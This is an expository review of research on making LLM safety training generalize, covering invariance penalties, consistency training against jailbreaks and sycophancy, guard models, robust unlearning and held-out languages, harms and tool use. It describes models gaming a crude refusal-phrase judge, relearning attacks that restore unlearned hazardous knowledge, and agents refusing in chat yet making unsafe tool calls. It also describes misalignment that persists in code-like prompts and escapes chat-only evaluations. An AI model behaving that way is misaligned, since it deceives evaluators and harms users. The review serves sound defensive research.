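Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, trained a classifier to filter toxic text from a language model's output. Each prompt produces its own distribution of text, so they treated prompts as environments and looked for a classifier whose way of judging toxicity works in all of them. They trained on comments from a news site and tested on text that GPT-3 wrote in response to two sets of prompts. Pooled training and the invariance methods used the same comments and the same small model, BERT.

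The comments had no ready-made environments, so Zheng, Shi and colleagues split them by date or by how often they mentioned identity groups. They also trained a classifier on either the scrambled words of each comment or its metadata alone. Such a classifier should learn mostly unstable features, so they grouped comments by its predictions.

When the penalty weight was chosen without any GPT-3 text, V-REx and two methods that match feature distributions did not significantly beat pooled training with any split. When it was tuned on samples of the GPT-3 text, V-REx with the metadata split cut the loss on one test set from 1.02 to 0.69. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts that a filter catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, well within the variation between runs. Tuning on the test environment also made V-REx look good in DomainBed.

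V-REx didn't remove a planted shortcut either. In another experiment, grammatical mistakes appeared in toxic comments during training and in non-toxic comments during testing. Test accuracy was 6% with pooled training and 16% with V-REx at its largest penalty, both far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A variance penalty helped more in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which added it to reinforcement learning from human preferences. The method needs no environment labels. Instead, a classifier sorts the model's responses into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The language model then learns to earn a high reward while keeping the gap between the groups small, and the two steps alternate. In practice, one group contained responses whose reward rose quickly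 in training, and the other those that improved slowly. When a response probably belongs to the slow group, the method also loosens the usual limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared methods on the same preference data. On harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, their model won 40% of comparisons against standard reinforcement learning with a drift limit and lost 26%. Without the variance penalty, it won 31% and lost 30%, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. Their model won about 30% of comparisons against direct preference optimization and lost about 30%.

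The tests outside the training data used harmful requests from a different dataset and asked for summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts. The method's lead over most baselines grew, though on summaries it shrank slightly against direct preference optimization and the model before reinforcement learning. These tests drew ordinary requests from new sources and did not include new attacks. The two inferred groups also don't correspond to languages, formats or anything else a developer could name, so it is hard to say which other shifts the method should cover.

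### Why equal risks can be the wrong target

In that experiment a single reward model scored every response, so neither group's rewards were more trustworthy than the other's. Wang and colleagues study the case where some scores are more trustworthy. They use AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, to build groups of safety prompts, each around one intent. The anchors in each group are prompts that require an answer in a strict format that a program can check, such as multiple choice. The other prompts are open-ended variants that wrap the same intent in common jailbreak templates, and a judge model has to score the responses. Wang and colleagues build similar groups for moral dilemmas and school mathematics, and train one model on all three subjects.

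The training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt, here three, and a program or judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the average score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. If the scores are 2.5, 2.5 and −1, the two good responses get 0.71 each and the bad one gets −1.41. The "group" in the method's name is this set of responses, not the set of prompts with a shared intent. Without a further penalty, this is pooled training, since it sums the objective over all prompts and never compares one prompt variant with another.

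For one anchor with risk $R_a$ and one open-ended variant with risk $R_o$, the V-REx objective, with its penalty on the variance of the risks, is

$$\tfrac12 (R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2$$

The penalty is symmetric, so training can shrink the gap by improving the open-ended variant or by making the anchor worse. For example, when $R_a = 0.1$, $R_o = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 5$, the objective is 0.50. If the model gets worse on the anchor and $R_a$ rises to 0.3, the objective falls to 0.45.

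The objective rewards a worse anchor whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $1/(R_o - R_a)$, which is 2.5 in this example. Wang and colleagues prove that above this threshold, apart from degenerate cases, some small change to the model's parameters lowers the objective while making the anchor worse. Improving the open-ended variant would lower the objective further, but that may be difficult if the jailbreak is effective or the judge is noisy. As in the earlier linear regression case, V-REx cannot tell a poorly fitted environment from an inherently noisy one, and here the model loses some of its reliable behavior as a result.

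Wang and colleagues replace the symmetric penalty with one that refers to the anchor:

$$\tfrac12 (R_a + R_o) + \lambda\,(R_o - \mathrm{sg}[R_a])^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes training treat the current value of $R_a$ as a constant, so the penalty no longer pushes the model to worsen the anchor. In the example, the pressure to lower the anchor's risk stays at 0.5 whatever the value of $\lambda$, while the pressure to lower the open-ended variant's risk rises from 0.5 to 4.5. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the anchor can still get worse as a side effect, because both kinds of prompt share the same parameters.

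If the open-ended variant has the lower risk, the penalty changes sign and works against further improvement on that variant. This helps when the model has learned to fool the judge, but does harm when the model really is better at open-ended prompts than at multiple-choice ones.

### The results with anchors

Wang and colleagues used each objective to train Qwen-2.5-14B, Alibaba's open 14-billion-parameter model, on the same prompt groups. The table shows each model's accuracy on individual safety prompts and its group accuracy, both in percent.

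| Objective | Prompts, in distribution | Groups, in distribution | Prompts, out of distribution | Groups, out of distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO alone | 97 | 71 | 73 | 14 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82 | 35 | 62 | 9 |
| GRPO with the anchored penalty | 98 | 85 | 88 | 61 |

Plain GRPO is nearly perfect on individual in-distribution prompts, but out of distribution it gets every prompt right in only one in seven groups. The anchored penalty more than quadruples that share. GSPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, gave similar results, with out-of-distribution group accuracy of 17% without a penalty, 13% with V-REx and 64% with the anchored penalty.

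The out-of-distribution percentages fit a test set of 102 groups, which gives counts of 14, 9 and 62. The difference between 62 and 14 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 14 and 9 could be. V-REx's harm is clearer on individual prompts, where it lowered scores by 11 points out of distribution and 15 in distribution. Its 35% in-distribution group score needs some caution, because the other models' scores match whole numbers of groups out of 104 and V-REx's exact score of 35.40% does not. It may be an average over several runs or come from a slightly different test set.

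The mathematics results support Wang and colleagues' explanation of why V-REx fails. A program can check most of the mathematics variants, so they differ little in reliability, and V-REx did little damage. Group accuracy fell from 65% to 61% in distribution and rose from 41% to 42% out of distribution. But the anchored penalty raised out-of-distribution accuracy to 61%, a large gain for a method meant to correct for unreliable scores.

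### What the anchored result depends on

All three objectives used the same groups, so more varied data can't explain the differences. However, the anchored penalty also uses the developer's judgment about which prompts have trustworthy scores, while GRPO alone and V-REx treat every score as equally reliable. A developer could use that judgment more simply by giving the anchors more weight in ordinary GRPO, but Wang and colleagues' baselines don't include this.

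The extra information also has to be right. A model may pick the safe option in a multiple-choice question because it recognizes which option sounds responsible, and its score is then weak evidence of how it handles a real request. The penalty compares average rewards, so the program's scores and the judge's scores must be on the same scale.

It is unclear how the penalty has such a large effect. Its gradient for an open-ended variant points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and differs only in size, so the method amounts to GRPO with extra weight on variants that lag behind their anchors. The rewards that Wang and colleagues list add up to between −2 and 3.75, and they set $\lambda$ to 0.0008. By their published formula, the extra weight is then less than 1%, which could hardly raise group accuracy from 14% to 61%. The training code may scale the two terms differently, for example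 by summing the penalty over all the words of a response but averaging the main objective over them, which would make the penalty hundreds of times stronger. By the same arithmetic, V-REx starts to reward a worse anchor only above a threshold weight of 0.17 or higher, about 200 times their $\lambda$. If they ran V-REx at a weight similar to $\lambda$, the theorem would explain its failure only if the code rescaled it too.

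In a stress test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a crude rule that gave full reward to any open-ended response containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". A model trained with GRPO alone quickly earned nearly full marks from the rule but scored badly with a strict judge. A model trained with the anchored penalty earned high marks from both. This suggests that reliable scores on some prompts can improve behavior on prompts whose scores are almost worthless. The mechanism is again uncertain, because a model with full marks on both kinds of prompt has no gap for the penalty to close.

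Wang and colleagues created the out-of-distribution split by having different models write the prompts, with a different procedure for constructing them. The shift is substantial, as plain GRPO's drop from 71% to 14% shows. But the split doesn't hold out a type of attack, so the result doesn't establish how the model would handle a family of jailbreaks that its training never included. Both splits also cover the same three subjects.

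Models produced all the scores for open-ended safety responses. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B rated each response on ten kinds of harm, such as fraud and self-harm. For the final evaluation, Wang and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI. Changing judges makes it less likely that the gains come from exploiting quirks of the training judge, but the two judges could still share a bias. Results from a single 14-billion-parameter model are also limited evidence about much larger ones.

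### Consistency with the model's own clean response

Consistency training uses the model's behavior when nobody is trying to mislead it as a trusted reference. Irpan and colleagues pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion. In the output version of their method, the model first answers the clean prompt, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

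The activation version instead minimizes the distance between the activations on the two prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\left(h_{\theta_{init},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right)\right\|^2$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the vector of activations at position $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with parameters $\theta$ reads the prompt $p$, and $\theta_{init}$ are the parameters before this training. The average covers only the stretch of text that both prompts share at the end, because matching all positions made training unstable. The stop-gradient does the same job as in the anchored penalty, since training can change how the model reads the wrapped prompt but can't move the target.

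For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues started from requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and kept the cases where the model refused the clean request but answered it when it was wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two numeric columns give the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded, and the last two give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

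| Training | ClearHarm jailbreaks | WildguardTest jailbreaks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Output consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

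Of the baselines, direct preference optimization comes closest to using the same data as output consistency. It used the same prompt pairs, with the response to the clean prompt as the preferred answer and the response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one, and it blocked jailbreaks about as well. The model fine-tuned on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, blocked fewer attacks but still answered more of the harmless requests. Output consistency is itself ordinary fine-tuning on augmented data, except that the model supplies its own labels. The experiments don't show that this gives a clear advantage on jailbreaks.

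Fresh labels mattered more for sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's wrong opinion. Irpan and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, resisted the user's suggestion 68% of the time before training and about 80% after either kind of consistency training. Output consistency training raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance from 86% to 89%. Training Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 instead lowered its resistance to 81% and cut its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions from 90% to 66%.

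In the jailbreak experiment, the model may have refused more harmless requests because of how the training data was selected. Every wrapped prompt in training ends in a refusal, so the wrapper predicts refusal perfectly. A model can then reduce its loss through a new shortcut, refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, instead of learning to ignore the wrapper. Gemini's answer rate fell by 25 percentage points on the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which imitate the style of jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless training examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would fix the problem.

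The success rates combine results on jailbreaks that appeared in training and ones that did not, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 68% to 3% carries over to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues also note that the method can only spread the behavior the model already shows on clean prompts, so it could make a model consistently unsafe if that behavior is bad.

When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B for output consistency on the sycophancy data, the distance between its activations on clean and wrapped prompts grew. Training for activation consistency barely reduced the output consistency loss. On Gemini, combining the two gave about the same results as output consistency training alone.

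### Guard models without a reference

A guard model is a second model that reads a response and estimates the probability that it is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports that one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, although both are refusals. Pinneri and Louizos train guard models to give the same score to every paraphrase of a response. A language model writes the paraphrases and then discards those that change the meaning, so nobody has to label the data.

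The training needs a target score for each set of paraphrases, but the data don't show which score is right. Using the average causes a problem like the one with V-REx. The guard models became consistent largely by drifting toward calling everything safe, and some stopped rating any response as clearly unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell slightly. Using the median had a similar drawback.

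Pinneri and Louizos therefore set the target according to how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, they use the 25th percentile, which is close to the main cluster of lower scores. If a few score much lower, they use the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, they use the 40th, which leans slightly toward "unsafe". With these targets, accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points for the three larger guard models. The rule replaces an anchor with the assumption that the model scores most paraphrases correctly, so it gives the wrong target when the model wrongly scores most versions of a harmful response as safe and only an unusual wording exposes the harm.

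The test of unseen shifts used responses rewritten as Shakespearean verse, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which occurred in training. The table gives the percentage of responses for which at least one rewriting flipped the guard's verdict, sorted by the guard's score for the original response. Meta's LLaMA Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are both the 8-billion-parameter versions.

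| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Ambiguous | Clearly safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA Guard 3, before training | 58.3 | 84.2 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA Guard 3, after training | 37.0 | 74.6 | 10.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, before training | 20.0 | 68.9 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, after training | 16.7 | 72.0 | 26.9 |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalize to new styles, but three of the six figures for these two models got worse. On ordinary paraphrases like those in training, the average flip rate had fallen from 45% to 25% for LLaMA Guard and from 28% to 9% for Granite Guardian. So most of the invariance was specific to the kind of rewording used in training. The study compares guard models before and after this training, but it doesn't include the natural alternative, a pooled baseline that learns from the same paraphrases with a correct label attached to each.

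### Unlearning that survives later fine-tuning

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, while preserving its other abilities. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can bring the knowledge back. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each dataset on which somebody might later fine-tune the model as an environment. The shift is therefore a change to the model's parameters, whereas in the other experiments it is a change to the text a model reads.

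They add the IRMv1 penalty to an existing unlearning objective $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^N \left\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell_i(w \circ \theta; \mathcal{D}_i)\right\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is one of $N$ fine-tuning datasets, $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on it, and $w$ is the same dummy multiplier as before. A small penalty on those datasets is meant to make fine-tuning less likely to undo the unlearning.

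The main experiments use Zephyr-7B, an open model, and WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The forgetting score is one minus the model's accuracy on the biology questions. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 0.75. The original model scores 0.36. One table row adds sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a rival method that makes the unlearned state less sensitive to small parameter changes. The third column averages over six fine-tuning tasks, including mathematics, news classification and sentiment analysis, and over several points during each run.

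| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated fine-tuning | After relearning attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RMU with the penalty on one dataset | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| RMU with the penalty on three datasets | 0.67 | 0.64 | not reported |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | not reported | 0.60 |

The single dataset was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the unlearning did not use the other five tasks. Forgetting after fine-tuning on those five averaged 0.65, about the same as after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The model learned the new tasks as well as before. With a second unlearning method, NPO, the gain was smaller, from 0.47 to 0.56.

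The penalty thus covered fine-tuning tasks that nobody had listed, but the theory of invariant risk minimization doesn't explain why, since one environment did as well as three. With a single environment the penalty would normally change nothing. It has an effect here only because the main objective is unlearning rather than good performance on the mathematics problems. The penalty probably acts as a general restraint on how fine-tuning moves the parameters, and measurements of those movements are consistent with this. After unlearning with NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the parameter changes that unlearning had made, with a cosine similarity of −0.41 between the two directions. With the penalty the similarity was 0.09, so the directions were almost unrelated.

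The baseline, RMU alone, was not trained on the mathematics problems. A fairer comparison would add them to the ordinary data that unlearning methods use to preserve a model's abilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that needs no extra data because it uses the hazardous text itself as the environment. It held up better than RMU alone but worse than the version with GSM8K, which suggests that the penalty accounts for part of the gain and the extra data for some of the rest.

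On another model, Llama 3 8B, the penalty was compared with TAR, which simulates future fine-tuning during training. With both methods, forgetting stayed at 0.70 after fine-tuning, but training took 7,442 minutes with TAR and 118 minutes with the penalty.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a relearning attack, which is a more realistic way to recover the knowledge than fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They fine-tuned each model on 60 examples of the hazardous text it was supposed to forget. Forgetting fell from 0.68 to 0.54 with the invariance penalty and from 0.66 to 0.60 with SAM. They attribute SAM's advantage to its use of prior knowledge about the attack.

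## Does ordinary safety training on a more varied list hold up on unlisted shifts?

Most developers keep the training objective the same and add more kinds of prompt to the training list. Researchers can test whether this protects against unlisted shifts by leaving one kind of prompt off the list and seeing how the model handles it.

### Leaving out a whole kind

The missing kind might be a language, a type of harm, a family of adversarial framings, or a way of acting such as calling software tools. Let $h_0$ be the rate of harmful responses to that kind of prompt before training, $h_{out}$ the rate after training without it, and $h_{in}$ the rate after training that includes it. The share of the protection that carries over is

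$$\frac{h_0 - h_{out}}{h_0 - h_{in}}$$

A share of 1 means that listing the missing kind would have added no benefit, and a share of 0 means that training on the other kinds did not help with it.

Testing for unlisted shifts requires leaving a whole kind of request, such as one language, out of training. A random split doesn't do this. Suppose a developer shuffles 10,000 requests in twenty languages and sets 1,000 aside for testing. Each language then has about 450 prompts in training and 50 in the test, so the test consists of new sentences in familiar languages. A model that has learned a separate rule for each language passes as easily as a model that has learned a single rule for all of them, but only the second would refuse harmful requests in a twenty-first language. The test also needs harmless requests of the kind left out, because otherwise a model that refuses everything unfamiliar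 would get a perfect score.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) tests this for refusal training. It fine-tunes the base version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on plainly worded illegal requests mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The evaluation uses plain requests from other collections and four families of adversarial framing that are absent from the training data. It samples several responses to each request instead of taking only the most likely one. This more lenient measure is meant to show whether the model cannot handle the unfamiliar framings or can but fails to use what it learned about safety in pretraining.

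### Mismatched generalization

This test checks for the failure that *Jailbroken* (2023) calls mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs well enough to answer them even though its safety training never reached them. *Jailbroken* distinguishes this from competing objectives, where an attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. A more varied list addresses the mismatch directly but probably does less about competing objectives, because that conflict can arise in familiar kinds of prompts.

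The smallest shift to test is a new variant of a known attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) made two versions of each of six attack strategies, one for training and an altered one for testing. For the strategy that encodes requests, for example, the altered version used a different code. They then fine-tuned a classifier that screens incoming requests, using one successful example of each strategy and many machine-written imitations of it. Averaged over the three language models the classifier protected, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the training versions and 93.6% on the altered ones. They set the classifier's threshold so that it would block no more requests than before.

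The transfer is strong, but relative to their initial success rates, altered attacks were still about sixteen times as likely to get through as attacks of the trained version. Another defense, in which a language model writes text patterns to filter out attacks, was among the best on the training versions, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones. Defenses that perform similarly on familiar attacks can therefore differ on unfamiliar ones.

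All six strategies were on the list, so the experiment gives no information about a seventh. It also used a separate classifier, and training one is easier than changing how a model writes its own answers.

### Held-out languages

Languages make a clean test because it is clear which language a prompt is in. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on harmful requests in up to twelve European languages, using direct preference optimization with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They started from copies of the models in which the internal direction that drives refusal had been deleted, so the models answered most harmful requests.

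The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still received a harmful answer after training, averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues class these six as low-resource languages, meaning that relatively little training text exists for them.

| Languages in training | Examples | Are the six in training? | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
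| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | No | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | No | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | No | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | Yes | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | Yes | 6.0 | 0.8 |

In the larger model, training in English alone gave more than 88% of the protection that the full list gave, and training in the six high-resource languages gave more than 94%. But the remaining failures matter more to an attacker, and English-only training left about twelve times as many of them as the full list. The extra languages helped unevenly. Going from one language to six cut the failure rate from 19.8% to 11.1% for Slovenian and from 13.5% to 5.8% for Slovak, but only from 7.5% to 6.7% for Latvian.

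The run without English is a true test of one missing language. Training on the other eleven cut the larger model's rate of harmful answers in English from 81.1% to 2.4%, compared with 0.0% when English was on the list. In the same run, the rate for Polish was 8.3%, even though Polish was on the list, compared with 0.6% in the run with all twelve languages. Differences of a few points between runs may therefore be noise.

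The smaller model did better on the six languages after training on English alone than after training on all twelve. But after English-only training, it also answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian questions in the right language far less often, with drops of nearly 40%. The low rate of harmful answers may be due to the model slipping into English, the language of its refusal training.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples for each. Safety training carried over well between Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related. The model trained on Portuguese gave harmful answers to 2.1% of Spanish requests, and the model trained on Spanish gave them to 1.9% of Portuguese requests. By comparison, the model trained on Portuguese gave harmful answers to 26.1% of Latvian requests. Relatedness doesn't fully explain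 the results, because Latvian and Lithuanian are also related, and training on either left a rate of 14% to 18% in the other. Training on English worked better for both, with rates of 3.4% in Lithuanian and 6.2% in Latvian. Averaged over the eleven languages missing from training, the rate was 2.7% after training on English and 22.0% after training on Latvian.

In these results, as in the theory, protection extends more easily to nearby environments than to distant ones. Distance seems to depend on both the languages themselves and how well the model has learned them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, finds that most studies attribute weak transfer to pretraining, which concentrates safety-relevant knowledge in high-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that prompts in low-resource languages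 are only weakly connected to the internal representations involved in English safety, though it presents this evidence as correlational.

Two features of the experiment probably make transfer look better than it would elsewhere. First, deleting one direction from a model leaves much of its earlier safety training in place, so a few thousand English examples may have restored the model's tendency to refuse in many languages. Second, the preferred response in every training pair is a refusal, and the checks on side effects were exam questions and simple writing tasks, which don't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

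Results for safety classifiers are similar. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained a classifier on between two and twelve languages and tested it on twenty. Performance rose substantially from two languages to four and then leveled off, and it was about as good on unseen languages as on seen ones. *CREST* (2025) sorted 100 languages into clusters and trained a classifier on one or two high-resource languages from each, thirteen in all, which is a practical version of the covering argument. Training a model to refuse seems to carry over to new languages less reliably. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), only four of the ten test languages were in the training data, and existing methods remained inadequate for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Javanese.

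### Held-out harms and framings

Adding languages usually also adds examples. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, kept the number of examples fixed and changed only their variety. They started with Mistral-7B, an open model, which they had trained only to be helpful and which gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time. They then produced each safety-trained version using 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. In the broad versions, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm, including weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. In the narrow versions, all 500 safety examples came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts.

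Many harmful requests belong to more than one category, so Del Pinal and colleagues removed the overlap between the training and held-out categories. The harassment set contained nothing that also involved weapons, and the set on illegal acts contained nothing that also involved misinformation. Otherwise, requests from a held-out category could have appeared in the training data under another label.

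Every narrow version was much safer than the starting model, both on a general safety benchmark and on the category missing from training. The worst of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often, but more than a third of its responses were still harmful. With the number of examples held constant, the broad versions, trained on a more varied list, were safer than the narrow ones.

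Good results on familiar harms also didn't predict which version would transfer best. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote the model answers under four sets of principles, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. The virtue ethics version was the safest of the broad versions, but among the versions trained only on harassment, the consequentialist one was significantly safer than the others. A developer who compares training recipes only on the harms they cover may therefore choose one that transfers badly, which is a version of the tuning problem in DomainBed.

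The evidence on adversarial framings is mixed. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer, check whether it is safe and only then reply. One version was trained on 63,000 examples from a single collection of jailbreaks, and a second was also trained on examples of three other attack methods. The second version was better at resisting two methods that were missing from both training sets. One of those two is closely related to a method in the larger set, so part of the gain is transfer between similar attacks. The larger set also had more examples, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because 500 examples were already enough for strong results.

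*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found almost no benefit from variety. Its method learns which attention heads (the components that move information between words) to strengthen or weaken, rather than retraining the whole model. The average rejection rate across attacks was 96.4% after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when the training data also included human-written jailbreak templates and machine-optimized strings. Training on the templates alone gave 98.3%. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused stayed between 10% and 11.5% throughout.

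Rejection rates were already so close to 100% that extra variety could barely raise them. The method is also much less able than ordinary fine-tuning to learn a separate rule for each framing. In the theory of Dwork and colleagues, a learner with fewer candidate rules needs fewer environments, which would explain why one environment was enough here.

### From chat to action

A model refuses in chat by writing a sentence, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) has to refuse by not taking an action. If safety training consists of chat, tool use is an unlisted shift that changes the form of both the request and the right response.

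*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested models in chat and with tools on 2,304 prompts and found that they would refuse an unsafe request in text and still make the corresponding tool call. In the worst cases, this happened with 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat, and a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its safety with tools. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusals also don't always carry over when language models control robots. Its evidence is weaker because each task had only one wording, the groups of trials were small, and a language model labeled the simulated trials. Both papers tested finished models, and outsiders generally can't inspect all of such a model's safety training. The gap is real, but something other than a missing kind of training data could be causing it.

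*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that trained models to refuse in plain text, with no tool calls among the examples, and then counted harmful tool calls on 296 behaviors that were not in training. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell without harming the legitimate behavior that the experiment checked. It fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Protection can therefore carry over from chat to tools, but the size of the effect varied threefold, each figure comes from a single training run, and the same training method did not transfer cleanly in every model.

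Chat training can also hide a problem that remains in other contexts. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model misbehaves far outside programming, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. When the instructions asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 0.41%, ten times as high as on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

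That left little misalignment, but mixing the two kinds of data in a single training run left much more. When trained on 20% insecure code and 80% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time in the code-like format. GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2% of the time in the code-like format. Both models would have passed an evaluation of only chat prompts.

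The chat examples taught these models to behave well in chat-like contexts, but the bad behavior survived where prompts resembled the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this kind of context-dependent misalignment in Anthropic's production training in 2025, after a model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic substantially reduced it with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behavior as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalize from it. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way did well on the standard tests, but misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the added instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

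Safety may also be harder to transfer than ability. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study this in a simple control problem. An agent observes the state $x_t$ of a system and chooses an action $u_t$, after which the state becomes

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance. A task is a matrix $Q$ that specifies how costly each deviation is, and the best policy for a task is a linear rule $u_t = K(Q)\,x_t$. The rule $K_{unsafe}(Q)$ is best on average, when disturbances are random. The rule $K_{safe}(Q)$ is best against the worst disturbances within a fixed limit.

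Slutzky and colleagues compare how fast the two rules change from task to task. The measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the rule per unit of change in the task. Under technical conditions on the matrices, they prove that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{safe}) \ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{unsafe})$$

Here $R$ sets the penalty for acting, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the matrices line up. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, the factor is $1/(6\|A\|)$, which is about 1.7 when $\|A\| = 0.1$ and about 17 when $\|A\| = 0.01$. At $\|A\| = 0.2$ the factor is below 1, so the theorem no longer shows that the safe rule changes faster, although the safe rule consistently did so in the paper's simulations.

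With a larger constant, each training task covers a smaller neighborhood of unseen tasks. If tasks differ in five independent ways, for example, doubling the constant multiplies the number of training tasks needed for the same coverage by roughly $2^5 = 32$.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks in a simulated web browser. GPT-5.2 was a safe teacher when its instructions included safety requirements and an unsafe teacher when they didn't. On the training tasks, the student's imitation error was similar for both teachers, at 16.5 for the safe one and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 for the safe teacher but only to 16.9 for the unsafe one. The gap was larger for a simulated drone on new destinations, with an error of 25 for the unsafe teacher and 145 and 194 for two safe ones.

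This is mismatched generalization in a controlled setting, because the same list of tasks was nearly enough to transfer the ability but not enough to transfer the safety. However, the error measures how far the student departs from its teacher, not how much harm it does. The theorem is also limited to linear systems, so it supports the explanation for language models only by analogy.

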